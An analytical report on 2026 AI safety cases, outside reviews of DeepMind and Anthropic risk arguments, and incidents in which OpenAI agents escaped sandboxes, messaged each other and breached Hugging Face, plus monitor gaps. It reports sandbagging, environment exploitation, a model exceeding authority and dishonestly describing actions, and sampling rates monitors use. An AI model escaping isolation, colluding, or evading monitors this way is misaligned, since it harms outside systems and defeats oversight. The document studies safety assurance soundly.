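AI developers have begun to publish safety arguments for systems that are still in use, whereas the inquiries into Challenger, Columbia and Nimrod examined such arguments after people had died. In 2026, outsiders reviewed several arguments by Google DeepMind and by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and found weak evidence, missing steps and unclear scope. Even so, the reviewers of Anthropic's reports kept agreeing that the risk was low, and in two cases they relied partly on evidence from outside the report.

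### Could Gemini 2.5 Pro scheme?

A model schemes if it secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind claimed that to cause such harm, a model would need both situational awareness (a working knowledge of its own circumstances) and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. It then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

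*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined this argument using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, which helps to counter the natural bias that authors have towards their own safety case. Contact with DeepMind was limited. The company clarified its top claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end.

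The reviewers had trouble establishing what the case covered:

- DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in it. The reviewers chose their own definition, which was losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.
- The "AI model" could mean the language model alone, or the model with its tools, memory and guardrails.
- "Internal deployment" could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search.
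- The reviewers could not tell whether the case included harm from honest mistakes, or from a person misusing a model that was also scheming.
- DeepMind did not say what behaviour would make the case invalid. This matters because situational awareness also makes a product more useful, so developers are working to increase an ability whose absence the case relies on.

The case also depends on the premise that an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. DeepMind argued by analogy with employees that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. DeepMind described its support for this premise as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph that contained neither.

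The reviewers looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, the usual checks missed a bad change to a powerful system, even though nobody had hidden it.

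Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. Both events were accidents, so they don't show how easily a saboteur could do the same on purpose. But the CrowdStrike outage still casts doubt on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. If that claim is false, Gemini could be dangerous even if it fails every stealth test.

### What the tests could support

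The reviewers asked how much more likely DeepMind's test results would be if its claims were true than if they were false. They judged that the results moderately supported narrow claims, such as that Gemini does not reliably show expert stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed. They found only weak support for the claims the safety case needs, which are about what Gemini could do in real use.

The stealth tests were also less independent than one would expect from their number, so they may share weaknesses, as the fictional developer's two payment safeguards did. The claims about the two abilities may also share a weakness. Suppose a reviewer has 10% doubt about each of DeepMind's claims that Gemini lacks stealth and lacks situational awareness. DeepMind's conclusion fails only if both claims are wrong. If the doubts are independent, the probability of this is 1%. But a model that recognised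 the tests and failed them on purpose (sandbagging) would appear to lack both abilities. If sandbagging accounts for half of each doubt, the probability that both claims are wrong is about 5%.

The reviewers developed three counter-cases, each attacking a different part of the argument:

1. DeepMind's tests cannot show that Gemini lacks the two abilities. The tests of situational awareness are narrow, the stealth tests overlap, and DeepMind did not prove that the model was not sandbagging. The reviewers argued that tests of a system's outward behaviour cannot by themselves justify a decision with such high stakes.
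2. The case relies too much on human oversight without specifying how that oversight works. AI systems act faster than employees, copies of a model can make the same mistake at once, and people may be unable to review all the output. Tired or hurried reviewers may also trust a system too readily.
3. Testing the product is not enough. Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices also require evidence about the process and the organisation that produced it.

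DeepMind had listed several defeaters of its own, which it called important, but it said the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the remaining risks, but they found no estimate of those risks and no explanation of why they were acceptable. Listing the defeaters therefore did not make them acceptable residual doubts under Assurance 2.0.

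It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as exploratory research. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision. Many of the gaps are just unfinished work if the case was research, but they are reasons to doubt the deployment decision if DeepMind relied on the case to make it.

The review has limits too. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, and some of the faults the review lists are departures from Assurance 2.0's notation rather than reasons to think Gemini is dangerous. DeepMind may also have had unpublished hazard analyses. The reviewers showed that the published argument did not establish its conclusion, but they did not show that Gemini could scheme.

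### March 2026: evidence that came after the launch

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, covered a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

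METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6's misaligned actions substantially enabling a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. But it thought several subclaims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was about how well Anthropic's alignment assessment could detect bad behaviour, since the model might have recognised that it was being tested and behaved better than usual. METR also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected it had missed more of the same kind.

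METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to launch the model. As with the Shuttle's safe returns, the value of this evidence depends on how much of that use tested the dangerous case. Weeks of ordinary use might not reveal a model that misbehaves only in rare, high-stakes situations.

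### May 2026: what correcting the errors did not repair

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk that Opus 4.6 or a less capable Claude model would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model.

METR concluded in its original review that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It gave several reasons:

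- The survey had too few respondents, and its questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.
- Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one.
- The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before it fully automated it.

METR then updated its review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make. The updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the revised section still did not adequately support its conclusion.

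Correcting a count may achieve little, as an invented survey shows. Suppose a company reports that 16 employees all answered "no" when asked whether a model could do their job. If they are a random sample, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 17% of all its employees would say yes. If the company then finds that one of the 16 never answered, the limit rises to about 18%. Even if the missing answer would have been yes, the limit would be about 26%. If 100 employees had all answered no, it would be about 3%.

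Correcting the count makes the report accurate, but the company's survey is still small. Even a larger survey would not fix the third problem, because a model can make researchers much faster without being able to replace any of them. In the terms used for finding 17, the correction fixes the fault but leaves the wider claim unsupported.

Yet METR agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. Since the model's release, however, METR's own evaluations had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and there were no public reports of it doing so. A decision-maker who saw only that METR agreed would not know that METR had relied on evidence from outside the report.

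METR published both versions of the review, each with an appendix explaining the differences, and recommended that people read the original. Without the original, nobody outside the two organisations could tell how much METR's criticism had changed the report.

### How Anthropic built its August 2026 argument

Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026) has 186 pages and covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, calls the misalignment argument the most formal of the three. That argument reaches its overall assessment from eight claims, and some of the limitations Anthropic lists correspond closely to particular claims.

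| Claim | What Anthropic claims | Related limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | These capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | |
| 3 | Unknown, severe misalignment that is pervasive is very unlikely | Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | It may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects |
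| 5 | Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | |
| 7 | Threat modelling is sufficient | |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody deliberately engineers is low | |

A fourth limitation is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, so an assessment of one model may not hold for the next.

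Claim 3 makes unnoticed pervasive misalignment very unlikely, and Claim 6 offers some protection if it exists anyway. But a model that can hide its goals from Anthropic's tests might also be able to hide its actions from Anthropic's monitors. Several other claims therefore depend on Claim 1.

Claim 3 has four supporting claims. Two of them rate unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely", one based on Anthropic's experience with earlier models and the other on its alignment assessment. The other two rate it "somewhat unlikely", one based on Anthropic's experiments with adversarial training processes and the other on the specific training the models received. Together, the four claims are supposed to make such misalignment "very unlikely".

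Four moderately strong reasons can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent enough. Suppose the odds that a model has hidden misalignment start out even, and each line of evidence divides them by three. Four independent lines reduce the probability to about 1.2%. If two of the lines amount to one, it falls to 3.6%, and if all four do, it falls to 25%. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them, so it may depend partly on the same kinds of test as the current assessment. METR had already questioned those tests in March.

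Claim 7 has the same role as the side claim in the ten-hazard example, because the whole argument fails if Anthropic has overlooked a route to catastrophe. Anthropic deserves credit for making it a numbered claim, since many safety arguments leave it implicit. But it takes up about two pages, compared with about twelve for Claim 3, and none of the four limitations is specifically about it. Anthropic seems to have given it much less attention, though page counts are a crude measure.

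Anthropic also assesses specific pathways to harm and lists considerations outside the section's scope before it gives its overall assessment of risk. That overall assessment covers only misalignment in high-stakes settings. Claim 8 partly covers combinations of misuse and misalignment, which the DeepMind reviewers had found missing. The section also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch errors but can't count as independent evidence about whether Claude models are misaligned.

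The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the report it published on 14 August, which covers the period to 15 July. The same report disclosed a serious gap in a safeguard against a different danger, the bioweapon filters mentioned in the headline. A reader who took the misalignment rating as a verdict on the whole company would have missed that gap.

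### October and November 2026: two reviews of the same report

METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They called the review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summed up METR's position as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

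METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by that date.

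These two judgements are compatible, because an early-warning threshold is useful only if a developer crosses it while the risk is still low. The disagreement still matters, because a developer that wrongly thinks it is below the threshold may postpone the precautions that the warning should trigger. The judgement about risk also applies to models that were almost four months old when METR published it.

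A companion METR report explains why the threshold was in question. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the review's "plausible" and wrote that, in her personal view, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

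In May, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking acceleration that falls short of full automation. Six months later, such acceleration was the main issue. Anthropic could have corrected every number in its February survey and still overlooked this issue.

### How much can access and redactions tell a reader?

The reviews differ in what the reviewers saw and in which risk they judged.

| Review | What the reviewers saw | What they judged | Result |
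|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind case, April 2026 | Published documents and a brief clarification | An argument about severe harm from scheming | Important gaps, but no estimate of the actual risk |
| METR, March 2026 | Unredacted report and other materials | Catastrophe enabled by Opus 4.6's misaligned actions | Very low but not negligible risk, with several weak subclaims |
| METR, May 2026 | The report and other non-public materials | Catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research | Inadequate evidence, but a conclusion METR accepted on other grounds |
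| METR, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report only | Catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low risk, with questions about method |
| METR, November 2026 | Private report and extensive non-public data | Catastrophe from the July models automating research | Low risk, but a threshold that Anthropic may have crossed |

Anthropic could redact any part of the October review or veto its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed no conclusions while Anthropic reviewed their work. A veto still weakens favourable reviews as evidence, because the public might never see an unfavourable one. METR's critical review in May is some reassurance that criticism of Anthropic gets published.

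In November, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. These terms were better, but Anthropic still redacted parts of the companion report. Thezvi quotes METR as saying that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted, and adds that these included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The November conclusions therefore draw on more evidence than the October ones, but readers can check less of the reasoning behind them.

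Some redactions are reasonable. Anthropic says it redacts text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighs the public benefit of publishing it. It made the redacted text of its Opus 4.6 sabotage report available to an internal stress-testing team and to its technical staff more broadly. The commercial reason needs more scrutiny than the safety reason, because the company is weighing its own interests against the public's.

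None of these reviews assesses the total risk from Anthropic's models. METR's two reviews of the August report cover two of its three threat models, leaving out chemical and biological weapons. METR's repeated agreements are also not separate confirmations, because Jurkovic and Barnes worked on both the March and the October reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but assesses only the risk of AI agents deploying themselves without authorisation.

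### Can developers test their way to a safety case?

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Researchers often justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but that precedent supports them only if they also adopt those industries' techniques.

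Feakins and colleagues mainly object that safety cases for AI tend to come after development, when the developer argues that the model is safe because tests found nothing seriously wrong with it. In aerospace, by contrast, an engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the evidence. They also object to splitting a safety case by stage, for example with a separate case for pretraining, the first stage of training. A choice made early in training can affect deployment, and separate cases make it harder to see the system as a whole. They warn that such work could become "paper safety", an exercise that merely confirms what a company already wants to do.

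Developers can partly answer this by pointing out that an engine's designers know what each component is for, while training produces behaviour that nobody specifically designed. Even a careful training process is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a careful engine design, so developers have to rely more on testing. But the DeepMind reviewers argued in their first counter-case that tests of outward behaviour are not enough by themselves either. If neither the process nor the tests can justify a high-stakes deployment, the developer can restrict how people use the model or show that other safeguards would contain it.

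Feakins and colleagues criticise earlier work for implying that arguments about a company's training and culture are relevant only to less capable AI. They think these arguments may matter more as systems become more capable and less transparent, because such systems depend more on the people who run them.

Anthropic's August report addresses some of this criticism. Two of the supports for Claim 3 concern training processes, and the report also describes a review process before internal deployment and the company's monitoring of internal use. But it still mainly assesses finished models, so it does not show that safety arguments shaped Anthropic's decisions from the start.

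Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also found DeepMind's case unusually explicit about its structure and possible defeaters, and they blamed its gaps on the state of the field, not only on DeepMind. They could criticise the case in such detail only because DeepMind had published it, and they worried that public criticism might discourage other companies from publishing theirs. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of Anthropic's periodic reports but came to value them because the company revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

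## Did the fixes after recent AI safety failures close the wider risk?

Outside reviewers judged Anthropic's and DeepMind's safety arguments mostly from documents and test results. In 2026, a series of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of the safeguards themselves, and the companies made repairs. At OpenAI, agents escaped again after two rounds of repairs, each time because of a different fault.

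### Repaired on 6 July, breached on 8 July

To measure how well its models can carry out cyberattacks, OpenAI runs them as agents in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet. In July 2026, agents in these tests escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The isolation failed at a shared server that supplied the agents with software packages. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, lists several earlier signs of trouble with that server.

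| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reached the internet through the server, and an internal team noticed unauthorised access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cyber test, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After another alert, responders found that agents had taken control of the server |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI blocked the known weaknesses and removed a shared credential from new work |
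| 7 July | Cyber tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents began to exploit a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same server |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and discover the link to Hugging Face |

The repair of 5–6 July may well have fixed the fault that had been found, since OpenAI describes the later flaw as a separate one. But the hazard was that agents could reach the internet through a shared service, and they did so again the day after the tests resumed. To close the hazard, OpenAI needed to ask what else was wrong with the server and why agents were attacking it. The agents had also been using the server to exchange messages, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know this or see why it mattered.

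Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight may make these signs look clearer than they were, as with the warnings before Challenger.

One cause of the breach was how OpenAI trained its agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports OpenAI's finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. OpenAI had also trained the main model involved while agents still had unauthorised internet access through the server. Patching the server could not undo anything the model had learned from that training.

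### Wider repairs in July and August

After the breach, OpenAI removed the server from that research environment. This dealt with all of its flaws there, including any that nobody had found. The company also shut down the family of research models involved. By 23 July, staff had reported that all of the models' workloads had stopped, but they later found another version of the model and shut it down on 29 July.

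OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) set out broader changes. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now required stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. It had also designed network controls so that one compromised service would not by itself give an agent internet access.

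OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous. Its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the July tests. From August, it required them for all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

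These repairs address the hazard because they can work no matter which flaw an agent finds. But in August OpenAI had only started to implement the new security requirements. Many workloads involving its next model, Astra, remained paused until the company could move them to the new environments.

### What failed and what worked in September

On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access from an environment that should have been isolated. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the network restrictions contained a configuration flaw. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October.

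The August controls should have prevented any single compromise from giving an agent internet access, but in September one configuration flaw appears to have been enough to do so. Either the controls were not designed to cover this kind of flaw or OpenAI had not finished implementing them.

However, OpenAI reports that its monitoring flagged the September escape within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, eleven days passed between the agents' first internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. The September incident therefore counts against the claim that OpenAI can keep a model isolated, but supports the claim that it can catch an escaped model before it does serious damage.

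That second claim depends on how quickly people act. Under the August rules, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a control that stops a research workload from producing more output within 35 seconds of an order. If an alert takes 15 minutes and staff use the full half hour, an escaped agent has about 46 minutes before it is stopped. That would have been soon enough in July, when the agents took more than 30 hours to breach Hugging Face after escaping, but a faster attack might be over by then.

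In October, OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages that agents can use instead. Training offline removes permitted connections that an agent could misuse. But the environment in the September incident was already supposed to be isolated, so the new rule still depends on the barriers that enforce it.

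OpenAI had its strongest models attack those barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists three kinds of weakness the models found: ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should be isolated. Engadget reports that OpenAI fixed flaws in the virtual machines and added checks for unauthorised collaboration. Finding such weaknesses through a deliberate search is much better than learning of them from another breach, but their variety, after two rounds of repairs, suggests that others remain.

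| Fix | What it could close | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the server's known weaknesses | The faults already found | Other flaws in the same server |
| Removing the server | All of the server's faults in that environment | Other routes out |
| Stronger isolation in August | Part of the hazard of escape | At least the flaw that mattered in September |
| Wider monitoring in August | Part of the hazard of an unnoticed escape | Behaviour that the monitors don't recognise |
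| Training without live internet | Misuse of permitted connections during training | Flaws in the barriers, and models in internal use |

### What a replay of a known incident can show

On 29 October, OpenAI reported that it had replayed the recorded July activity with its new monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company as believing its responders would have had time to intervene. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) notes that the replay is the company's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published.

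If OpenAI's account is right, the replay shows that the new monitors can recognise what happened in July. But it leaves several things untested:

- **The response.** On 27 June, staff received a real alert, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. The new 30-minute rule should make this less likely, but only a drill or a real alert can show whether people follow it.
- **Other escapes.** OpenAI knew about the July incident when it expanded its monitoring. By the 3/*n* rule, the monitors would have to catch about 30 out of 30 varied escapes before anyone could say, with 95% confidence, that they miss fewer than 10%.
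- **Agents that adapt.** Agents in a recording can't change their behaviour because of a new monitor, but a future model might.
- **Coverage.** The replay assumes that the monitors are running. OpenAI says they now cover every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, but only "most" workloads of somewhat less capable models.

The September alert is better evidence on the second point, because it came from a new incident that nobody had chosen as a test. However, OpenAI could report that escape because the monitors caught it, and an escape the monitors missed might not appear in any report.

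In July, OpenAI described testing new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved during internal use. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, but they missed some, all of which the company judged to be of low severity. In one missed case, a model tried without a good reason to reach machines belonging to other employees, and failed. Whether that deserves a low rating depends on what the model could have done if it had succeeded.

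The current monitoring has four layers, but they don't provide four independent chances to catch a problem. According to Diario TI, inexpensive detectors first screen the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to a reviewing model, which can pass it on for deeper investigation. If the detectors miss a new kind of misbehaviour, the later layers will normally never see it. OpenAI therefore also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the traffic that the detectors did not flag. This sampling is much more likely to reveal repeated misbehaviour than a single harmful act. If a model does one harmful thing that the detectors miss, the chance that the sample includes it is only 5%. If it does 20 such things and OpenAI samples each one separately, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 64%.

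METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during a pilot review in July and August. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators had not verified the fixes, so such findings would still be open under the NRC's rule.

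### Safety cases for training and reviews between stages

OpenAI proposed on 28 September, while its own training was still stopped, that frontier training runs should require structured safety documentation. It divided its initial guidelines into technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Including the investigations makes it harder to treat a past incident as closed, because the developer has to address it when arguing for further training.

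OpenAI acknowledged that AI safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure that the proposal would be enough but thought that fully implementing it would greatly improve on current practice.

On 18 November, OpenAI described stage reviews in which it relies on different safeguards at different stages. During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain that the model is aligned. The model has access to more systems once employees or customers use it, so OpenAI then relies more on alignment and on controls built into the product. At each stage, the company evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and reach.

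None of the individual repairs could settle whether the wider risk has been closed. That judgement has to be made about the decision as a whole, and much depends on who makes it. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee, which leaves it unclear when anyone outside the development team has to agree.

The reviews between stages would probably not have prevented the July incident. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and it did the damage during an evaluation in the research stage. A safety case for its training might have revealed that the training rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. To prevent a similar breach, OpenAI would also have to apply the same standard to evaluations of models that will never leave research.

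More encouragingly, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because, in internal tests, it was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. A review of the release decision itself can therefore block a launch. The tests also show that OpenAI's newer models still tended to exceed their authority.

Fixes that rely on monitoring may also not last. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December, describes OpenAI's finding that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. OpenAI's leaders propose shared limits on AI capabilities, and each company would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before its models exceed a limit. For the first limit, they want the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor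 the models. They left open how this would be enforced.

Outsiders may soon be able to check more of OpenAI's claims. In November, the company named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports one critic's objection that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Better access would help establish how many incidents have occurred. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the alleged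 number is even roughly right, the repairs described here address only a small share of the incidents.

### Eleven months without Anthropic's filters

Anthropic uses automated filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it disclosed that these filters did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. People working for outside vendors use and assess the models on these platforms. The gap covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web.

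According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, removing evidence that could have revealed the problem. The account does not explain how Anthropic eventually discovered it. If a routine check found this gap, it might also find the next one, but a lucky discovery would be no reason to expect that.

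The gap ended in April 2026, but someone could have misused the models before then. To check, Anthropic had another model search the transcripts the company had kept. The search flagged 62 that did not come from authorised attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. Anthropic also argued that a person would need repeated help over weeks to make real progress towards a weapon.

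The search is more convincing for persistent users because it had many chances to catch each one. If it recognised only half of all harmful conversations, and its misses were independent, it would miss all 20 harmful conversations from one user about one time in a million. But it could have missed all 20 if the user's wording consistently fooled it. The search also could not cover deleted transcripts, and the result comes from Anthropic itself.

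Ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic also retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though the rating is still no higher than "low". Anthropic had published its previous Risk Report in February, when the filters were still off for this traffic. A developer that restores a safeguard also has to correct the risk rating from the months when the safeguard was missing.

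Other traffic was also outside Anthropic's safeguards. In one incident, an employee's agents ran without monitoring on a sensitive computer cluster, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic learned of the incident from the damage. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented it, but when it wrote the report, its monitoring still did not cover all employees.

According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating all occurred on a part of the system where the company monitored only a 0.2% sample of traffic. At that rate, an agent could make about 350 harmful exchanges before the sample had a 50% chance of including one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company later expanded monitoring to "most" other internal use of its advanced agents. The company is also building controls to stop employees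 from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

### Three intrusions, then a fourth

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had intruded into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests in environments run by other companies. Anthropic responded by asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. The request covers more than the testers involved in the known incidents, but a commitment to best practices is a weaker barrier than a technical control.

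Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote that the company had not fully answered questions about which periods, models and kinds of test these runs covered, or whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Without those answers, the number of runs does not show how complete the review was.

In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. It is unconfirmed whether a wider review of past runs found it. If the incident was among the 141,006 runs, the first review missed it, and Anthropic would need to search those runs again with a better method. If it was outside them, Anthropic would need to search other runs of the same kind. If it happened after the review, the review may have been sound, but the repairs had not yet removed the hazard.

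## How should a closure decision be written down?

A closure record has to include its limits. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell what has been settled, as with Anthropic's review of its past test runs. Three public bodies already keep records that distinguish completing an action from reducing a risk, each in a different way.

### The NTSB has eight ways to close a recommendation

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and sends recommendations to whoever is best able to act on them. NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines eight basic "closed" statuses:

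| Closed status | Why the NTSB closed the recommendation | What may still be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds Recommended Action | The recipient did more than the NTSB envisioned | Anything the action did not fix |
| Acceptable Action | The recipient did what the NTSB recommended | Anything the action did not fix |
| Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient met the objective in another way | Anything the action did not fix |
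| Unacceptable Action | The recipient disagreed and more discussion would not help, or it missed the deadline | Possibly the whole hazard |
| Unacceptable Action/No Response Received | The recipient never replied | Possibly the whole hazard |
| Reconsidered | The recipient gave good reasons for refusing, already complied, or was the wrong one to ask | Depends on the reason |
| No Longer Applicable | Events overtook the recommendation, for example because the company went out of business | Depends on the event |
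| Superseded | The NTSB issued a better recommendation that includes the old one | Whatever the new recommendation covers |

If the recipient has only planned an acceptable action, the recommendation stays open.

NTSB (2019) announced the closure of eight recommendations connected with its list of most wanted safety improvements. They included four closed with acceptable action, one with an acceptable alternative, one with action that exceeded the recommendation, and one with unacceptable action. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* lists 67 acceptable and nine unacceptable closures for 2025. In a log with a single "closed" status, the nine would look the same as the 67.

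The "superseded" status also keeps unfinished work traceable. In its report on the 2009 crash of a Colgan Air plane, reproduced in NTSB's *Previously Issued Recommendations Reclassified in This Report*, the board closed recommendations A-03-53 and A-03-54 as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded" and named A-10-12 as their replacement. A reader can see that the recipient's action was inadequate and which recommendation to follow next.

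The NTSB's statuses show how well an action meets a recommendation, though, not how much risk remains. If the board recommended too little, a recipient could earn "Acceptable Action" and still leave travellers in danger.

### GAO judges the wider area separately

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, makes the wider judgement in a separate process. It closes each recommendation with one of only two statuses, listed in GAO's *Recommendations* as "Closed-implemented" and "Closed-not implemented". In a 2008 report on the Department of Defense, GAO said that an action counts as implementation if it meets the spirit of the recommendation. GAO used "Closed-not implemented" if the department did not intend to act or the recommendation was no longer valid.

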